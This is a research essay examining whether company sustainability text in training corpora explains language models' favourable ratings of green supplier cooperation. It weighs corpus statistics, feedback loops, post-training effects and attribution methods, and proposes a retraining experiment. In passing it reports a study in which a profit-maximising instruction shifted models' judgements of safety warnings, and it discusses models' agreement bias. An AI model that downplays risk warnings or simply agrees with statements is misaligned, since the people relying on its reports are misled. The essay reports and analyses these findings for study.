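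Parmar and colleagues classified more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl and found that finance was among the least common subjects. Finance and business was the third largest of Wettig and colleagues' 24 topics, but the two studies probably defined the category differently. To fill the gap, Parmar and colleagues also recommend adding specialised text, such as the documents that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A model would learn a more guarded style from these than from sustainability reports, because companies have to describe their risks in their annual filings.

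### Text by companies and text about them

The 7.5% for finance and business is a poor estimate of how much companies write. The category covers taxes, insurance, credit cards and personal finance as well as marketing and corporate communication, so it includes newspaper articles about banks and blogs about saving for retirement. It also leaves out a lot of company writing, because each page has only one topic. A carmaker's page about electric vehicles would probably count as transportation, and a mining company's page about water as industry.

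Most writing about the environment falls elsewhere too. Wettig and colleagues put environmental science under science and technology, and activism under politics. Suppose a cement company announces a plan to halve its emissions, a newspaper reports the plan, a campaign group calls it inadequate, and researchers later check whether the company kept its promise. A keyword search for "emissions", "suppliers" and "sustainability" could match all four documents, but the company wrote only one. A model could learn to support environmental cooperation from any of them.

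The format categories come closer to identifying the author. Organisations' announcements and "About" pages made up 5.1% of the tokens before filtering, although they also include text by universities, charities and government agencies. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format were nearly independent of each other. If that held exactly, the share of text that was both about business and in one of these two formats would be

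$$0.075\times0.051\approx0.004,$$

or 0.4%. The same calculation gives 0.15% after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 0.05% after the DCLM filter. The real shares are probably higher, because organisations that write about themselves are more likely than other authors to write about business. But only part of this text concerns sustainability, so its share could still be well under 1%.

No one appears to have published the share of corporate sustainability text in any leading commercial model's corpus. Parmar and colleagues note that most developers of such models don't disclose how they build their corpora. Penedo and colleagues point out that even some models with freely available weights, such as Llama 3, have unpublished training sets.

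Researchers could measure how much of companies' sustainability language is in an open corpus. They would need a list of companies' web addresses. A short list of large sites would not be enough, because in Wettig and colleagues' corpus about 18,500 sites had more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million had fewer. Researchers could then count the tokens about sustainability from those addresses and compare them with the tokens on the same subject from news sites, universities and campaign groups. Ideally, they would count before and after the quality filter, because the filter may change the balance between companies and their critics.

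### Models as authors of company text

Text written by companies is becoming harder to separate from text written by models. Liang and colleagues estimate that by September 2024, models had written or substantially changed about a quarter of the text in press releases on one distribution service. Common Crawl can collect such a release once it is online, and a developer can then train a new model on it. Any slant the first model added would then be in the new model's training data.

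Some quality filters could strengthen this loop. The DCLM filter favours text that resembles conversations with GPT-4, so it might score a chatbot's press release higher than a person's. But it removes most announcements by organisations, whoever wrote them. Wettig and colleagues did not examine whether the few that remained were more often written by chatbots.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how far the loop could go. Suppose that a share $h$ of human-written company text supports a policy, that models write a share $m$ of new company text, and that a model's text supports the policy more often than its training text did, by a fixed amount $d$. If $x_t$ is the share in favour in one generation of training text, the share in the next is

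$$x_{t+1}=(1-m)h+m(x_t+d).$$

Over many generations this settles at

$$x=h+\frac{m\,d}{1-m}.$$

With $h=0.8$ and $d=0.1$, support rises from 80% to about 83% if models write a quarter of the text, and to 90% if they write half. The loop adds little while people write most of the text, but its effect grows quickly as their share falls. The calculation exaggerates the speed of the change because it replaces all the training text in each generation, whereas developers keep using older text.

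The least certain number is $d$. It could be close to zero for press releases, where the company supplies the message. It could even be negative, because a company that wants to avoid political attention can ask a model to remove every reference to climate change. The resulting text would slightly reduce the share of sustainability language in the next training corpus.

Researchers could look for the first part of the loop in an open corpus by applying a quality filter to press releases from before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They could then use Liang and colleagues' method to estimate the share of model-written text among the releases the filter kept and among those it rejected. If the share was higher among the kept releases, but only after the launch, that would mean the filter was selecting model-written text. Researchers could also compare how strongly the kept and rejected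 releases supported environmental measures, ideally for companies with similar records, so that a difference in tone would not simply reflect what the companies had done.

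## Does corporate sustainability language explain the models' answers?

All five models in the study by Ontrup and colleagues gave high ratings to green cooperation. The researchers took this as a sign that the training data is generally favourable to it, "potentially reflecting the increasing prominence of sustainability discourse" in business literature and company communications. The reasoning has four steps:

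1. The models rate environmental cooperation highly.
2. Models tend to reproduce the views in their training text.
3. Business writing has come to discuss sustainability more.
4. So business writing may be the reason for the high ratings.

The first three steps are broadly right, and "potentially" is a fair hedge. But the conclusion also requires that the models were trained on enough business writing, and that their ratings would have been lower without it. Ontrup and colleagues examined no training text, so they had no evidence on either point. The third step also describes a change over time, but they tested the models only once, in August 2025. The models could have given the same ratings if business writing had always been this green.

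High ratings alone can't favour this explanation over others that lead to the same ratings. Suppose there are five possible explanations, each with a 20% chance of being right, and high ratings are 90% likely under every one of them. By Bayes' rule, the chance that business writing is the right explanation is then

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{5\times0.2\times0.9}=0.2,$$

exactly what it was before anyone tested a model. Only a finding that is more likely under one explanation than another can change these odds.

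"Business literature" also covers more than what companies write about themselves. Ontrup and colleagues cite management research that links green supply chains to a higher return on assets. If a model learned from such research, its answers would reflect evidence, even if its training data contained no corporate sustainability reports.

### The two citations

For the second step, Ontrup and colleagues cite two works, neither of which is about business or the environment. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) review research on social bias, which they define as unequal treatment of social groups that arises from historical inequalities in power. A typical example is a translation program that treats the speaker as a man by default. They say that models pick up stereotypes from internet text, but they also list three other sources of bias: the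 training procedure, the tests that developers use, and the setting in which people use the model. The training procedure can amplify a bias beyond what the text contains. The review therefore supports the idea that text matters, but gives no reason to look only at text.

The other citation is to *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024), written by one of the four researchers behind the green cooperation study. Aksoy gave four models a 36-item questionnaire in eight languages about moral values such as care, loyalty and authority. The instructions included nearly the same list of banned words. The answers varied with both the model and the language, and 19 of 24 comparisons between a model and human respondents showed a significant difference. Aksoy suggests training data as a possible cause but did not inspect any. The later study therefore supports its explanation by citing a paper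 that did not establish whether training data caused the answers.

There is better evidence for the second step. Ceron and colleagues found that models lean the same way politically as their training data, and Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers by changing its training text. But neither study examined company writing separately.

### Five explanations

The explanations below can all be partly right, but they lead us to expect different things.

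| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Company text | Answers present sustainability as profitable, with few trade-offs and little blame for companies. Support rises and falls with companies' own writing, and is strongest when a prompt reads like that writing. |
| Environmental support across the wider web | Base models already lean green. Support extends to taxes and regulation. |
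| Post-training | The lean appears or grows sharply after pretraining, and varies between developers. |
| Agreement bias | Models also agree with statements against sustainability. |
| Scientific consensus | Answers follow the evidence, and are greenest on factual questions. |

The evidence that the models frame sustainability as companies do is mixed. The chatbots that van der Ven tested rarely blamed businesses or investors, and a company report would not either. Ontrup and colleagues' models agreed that profit and responsibility are compatible, but so did people who answered the same questionnaire.

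Li and Yu found that only some of the models' answers fit company writing. In the role of fund managers, models expected companies with good environmental and social records to outperform. But in the role of private investors, no model said it would buy ESG shares because it expected them to outperform. The models either gave moral reasons or cited protection against climate risk. A model that had learned mainly from company reports, which mostly give economic reasons, should have mentioned profit more often.

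The models also differed from real fund managers most on the environment. They rated the financial importance of ecological impacts at 3.16 out of 4, compared with the managers' 2.23, but were much closer to them on diversity and the treatment of suppliers. Sustainability reports cover all of these subjects, so climate news or science would explain this pattern somewhat better than company text would.

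There is little evidence on whether models' support for sustainability follows the trend in company writing. *Greener Than Humans?* found no clear link between a model's green score and its release date, but the 31 models differed in many other ways.

Prompts that suggest a corporate setting often make answers less green, as the finance director role and Ontrup and colleagues' market culture did. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports a related effect in eight models. An instruction to maximise profit shifted their judgements of ambiguous safety warnings by 6.8 percentage points, even when it came with a warning against failing to report serious risks. Companies write about both profit and sustainability, so a business prompt could lead a model to draw on either kind of text. The supplier questionnaire may have led models to draw on sustainability text, since a phrase like "reduce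 environmental impact of our activities" could come straight from a sustainability report. Researchers could check this by rewriting the same statements in the words of a journalist or a campaigner. If company text is the source, the ratings should fall.

The evidence better supports the main prediction of the wider-web explanation. The base models that Ceron and colleagues tested already leaned towards environmental protection, including regulation, as did the political documents in their corpora. Company text could still have contributed, because their method would have filtered out most company reports as politically neutral.

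Agreement bias could account for some of the ratings from LLaMA and DeepSeek, but it doesn't fit the greener answers from GPT-4o and Claude. Scientific consensus could explain why models accept that climate change is dangerous. It doesn't explain as well why many models proposed a carbon price below their own estimate of the damage, or why chatbots kept recommending public education despite research suggesting that it doesn't work.

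### How post-training can turn a lean into near-unanimity

Base models favor sustainability only weakly, so something else probably produced ratings as extreme as Claude's. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how post-training could do this. They took US poll questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then built 11 sets of post-training examples, in which one group's answer appeared in from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%, and trained three base models on each set using five combinations of methods.

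The models' answers were more one-sided than the examples on questions the examples covered, and moved in the same direction but less far on other questions. Most of the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers let the models reason before answering. Ontrup and colleagues told their models to give no reasoning, which may have made a moderate lean look extreme.

Liu and colleagues also used the trained models as teachers for smaller ones. The smaller models picked up the teachers' political preferences even from examples that contained no opinion questions. Models from different companies could therefore share a view because one learned from another's output, even if neither learned it from business writing.

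Post-training can push a model toward a view only if the base model or the post-training examples already favor it. It could have strengthened a view that came from company text, so evidence that post-training shaped the answers is not necessarily evidence against the business-writing explanation.

### The split over stockholders

Claude firmly rejected the statement that nothing else matters if the stockholders are unhappy, while LLaMA agreed with it. Both probably learned from much the same English-language business writing, so even if that writing explains why they agreed about suppliers, their disagreement about stockholders must have another cause. Ontrup and colleagues suggest differences in training data or fine-tuning. But training data or fine-tuning could also have produced the high green ratings, and the researchers give no reason for using them to explain the disagreement but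 not the ratings.

One possible defence is that business writing is nearly unanimous about green cooperation but divided about shareholder primacy. However, a model that matched divided text would give varied answers, and most of the models hardly varied. Claude's standard deviation on the shareholder statement was 0.39 and DeepSeek's was 0.40. The defence therefore works only if post-training turned a divided view into a firm one, in opposite directions for different models. This is possible, because a small difference in the training examples could lead two models to opposite answers. Agreement bias is a simpler explanation for LLaMA and DeepSeek, and it doesn't depend on the views about stockholders in business writing.

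### Comparing models

A model's answers can't separate these explanations very well, so researchers need to compare models whose training differs in a known way.

They could start with a base model and its finished version. Base models answer questionnaires erratically, but researchers can avoid this by comparing the probabilities of two sentences. For example, they could measure

$$m=\ln p(\text{"…is worth the cost"})-\ln p(\text{"…is not worth the cost"})$$

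after the words "Working with suppliers to cut emissions". A positive $m$ means that the model finds the favourable ending more likely. That might only reflect how common each ending is, so the researchers should subtract the value of $m$ for a sentence about shortening delivery times. If the difference is already large in the base model, post-training did not create the lean. This comparison can't tell company text from other pretraining text.

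Comparing models with different data cut-off dates could test the supposed rise and fall. Commercial models are poorly suited to this because their size and post-training change along with their training text. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, which are better suited. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes them as yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. Researchers could measure $m$ in each version and compare it with yearly counts of company and news writing about sustainability.

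If both kinds of writing grew together, either could explain a rise in $m$. The most useful years for separating them would be those in which only companies wrote less about climate, but the series ends before much of the recent American retreat. Giving every model the same fine-tuning may also hide differences between them. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned every version on the same pre-1999 material, and its authors suspect that this diluted what each had learned from its own period.

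A stated cut-off date can also be misleading, because a model with a recent cut-off can still have learned mostly from older writing. According to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), OLMo2-7B has a cut-off of December 2023, but one method, which dates a model by how well it predicts text, placed it in September 2018.

### Matching an answer to documents

A different approach is to start with a model's answer and look for its source documents. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for Olmo models by searching all 4.6 trillion tokens of their training data, including post-training data.

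The program first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the data, keeping only the longest version of each. This takes seconds because its index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. It then scores each stretch by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens and keeps those with the lowest scores, which tend to be long or unusual. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23. Finally, it retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many words they share with the question and answer.

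The program's developers warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. "Strongly agree" appears in so many documents that the program cannot usefully trace a questionnaire answer. A longer answer might contain "shared value across our supply chain", but finding that phrase in a company report would not show that the model's support for cooperation came from that report.

OLMoTrace also misses ideas that a model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often lost the source of longer pieces of computer code once someone had renamed the variables. It would have the same problem with a model that paraphrases a sustainability report.

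### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how an answer would change if developers removed one training document and trained the model again. For a training document $z$ and an answer $z'$, the score is

$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

$L$ is the training penalty, and $\nabla L$ measures how it changes with each of the model's internal numbers. $H$ describes how sharply the average penalty curves. A positive score means that removing the document should make the answer less likely.

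Suppose a model trained on the invented corpus of 80 supportive and 20 opposing documents has only one internal number, the log-odds of support. The slope of the penalty is −0.2 for a supportive document and 0.8 for an opposing one, and the curvature is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For a supportive answer, each supportive document scores (−0.2)(−0.2)/0.16 = 0.25, and each opposing document scores (0.8)(−0.2)/0.16 = −1. Dividing these scores by the 100 documents gives the estimated effect of removing one document. Removing a supportive document raises the penalty for the supportive answer by 0.0025, and removing an opposing one lowers it by 0.01. Retraining the model without the document gives almost the same results.

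The estimate is less accurate for groups of documents. The corpus had 30 company documents, 29 of them supportive, and their estimated effects add up to a 0.0625 rise in the penalty. Retraining without any of the 30 lowers support from 80% to 73% (51/70) and raises the penalty by 0.094, so the summed estimate is a third too low. Support remains high after the removal because most of the other documents are also supportive.

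The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the penalty, which rarely happens, and researchers can only approximate $H$ in a large model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether the method still finds the right text. They trained small models with and without the sentences that could have taught them a particular fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For the facts that only the model trained with those sentences had learned, they looked at which sentences received the highest scores.

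At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds mentioned only one, such as Warsaw without Poland. The method did better on some points of grammar, where up to 86% of the top ten contained the relevant construction. An opinion has no fixed pair of names to search for, so its sources are probably at least as hard to find as those of a fact.

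Researchers can also easily mistake a document on the right subject for the source of a model's answer. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine models further on invented encyclopedia articles, so they knew where the relevant knowledge came from. The best existing search method put the right article in its top ten only 37.3% of the time, and their own method raised this to 52.2%. In sustainability, a campaign group's attack on a company's climate plan might share most of the plan's vocabulary while arguing the opposite.

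Influence scores are therefore most useful for choosing text to remove in a real retraining experiment. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used them this way to study grammar. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the sentences that contained the pattern and found the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. Retraining without these 60,000 sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.

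For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 of them did less damage than removing the indirect examples. A model may also learn to favour green cooperation from text that never mentions suppliers. If so, removing the obvious documents would have little effect, and influence scores could help find the less obvious ones.

### A test that company text could fail

The most direct test is still to remove company writing about sustainability and retrain. Using an open corpus, researchers could prepare five versions of the training text:

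| Version | Text removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No company sustainability | Company writing about sustainability |
| No news or campaigns | The same number of tokens on the same subjects from news outlets and campaign groups |
| Neither | Both of the above |
| No other company text | The same number of tokens of company writing on other subjects |

Unrelated documents would fill the gaps. The last version shows whether company style matters apart from what companies say about sustainability.

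The researchers would train five models on each version. As Dai and colleagues did, they would use the same five starting points for every version, so that differences in starting points don't look like effects of the text. They would then test all 25 models before and after identical post-training.

The main questions would be about working with suppliers to reduce pollution, including some where the greener supplier charges 10% more. Some questions would reverse the statements to detect agreement bias, and others would be about shorter delivery times or new national parks. Each question would have three versions, written as a questionnaire item, a line from an annual report and a line from a newspaper.

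Suppose support for green cooperation is 80% with the full text, 77% without the news and campaign text, and 70% without the company sustainability text. If removing other company text makes no difference, that would be strong evidence that companies' writing about sustainability has a particular effect. The explanation would gain more support if the drop were largest for the annual-report wording and close to zero for national parks. If results typically vary by two points between training runs (one standard deviation), the standard error of a difference between two groups of five is

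$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{5}+\frac{2^2}{5}}\approx1.3$$

points. The seven-point gap would be much too large to put down to chance, but a gap of two points would not be.

Removing equal amounts of text compares the sources' influence per token. News and campaign groups could still have had more influence overall if they wrote ten times as much about the subject, so the researchers would also need to count how much text of each kind the corpus contains. The results would describe these models, but for GPT-4o or Claude, only the developer could check how much company text the training data included.

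Support might barely fall when either source is removed alone but fall sharply when both are removed. In that case, either source would be enough to sustain the view. Company text could then have produced the high ratings, even though they would have been much the same without it.

The clearest evidence against the explanation would be that removing company sustainability text makes no difference. Support would stay within about three points of the full version, a margin set in advance, and the "neither" models would be as supportive as those that lost only news and campaign text. If support did not drop with the annual-report wording either, the researchers would have good reason to reject company sustainability writing as the source of these models' support.
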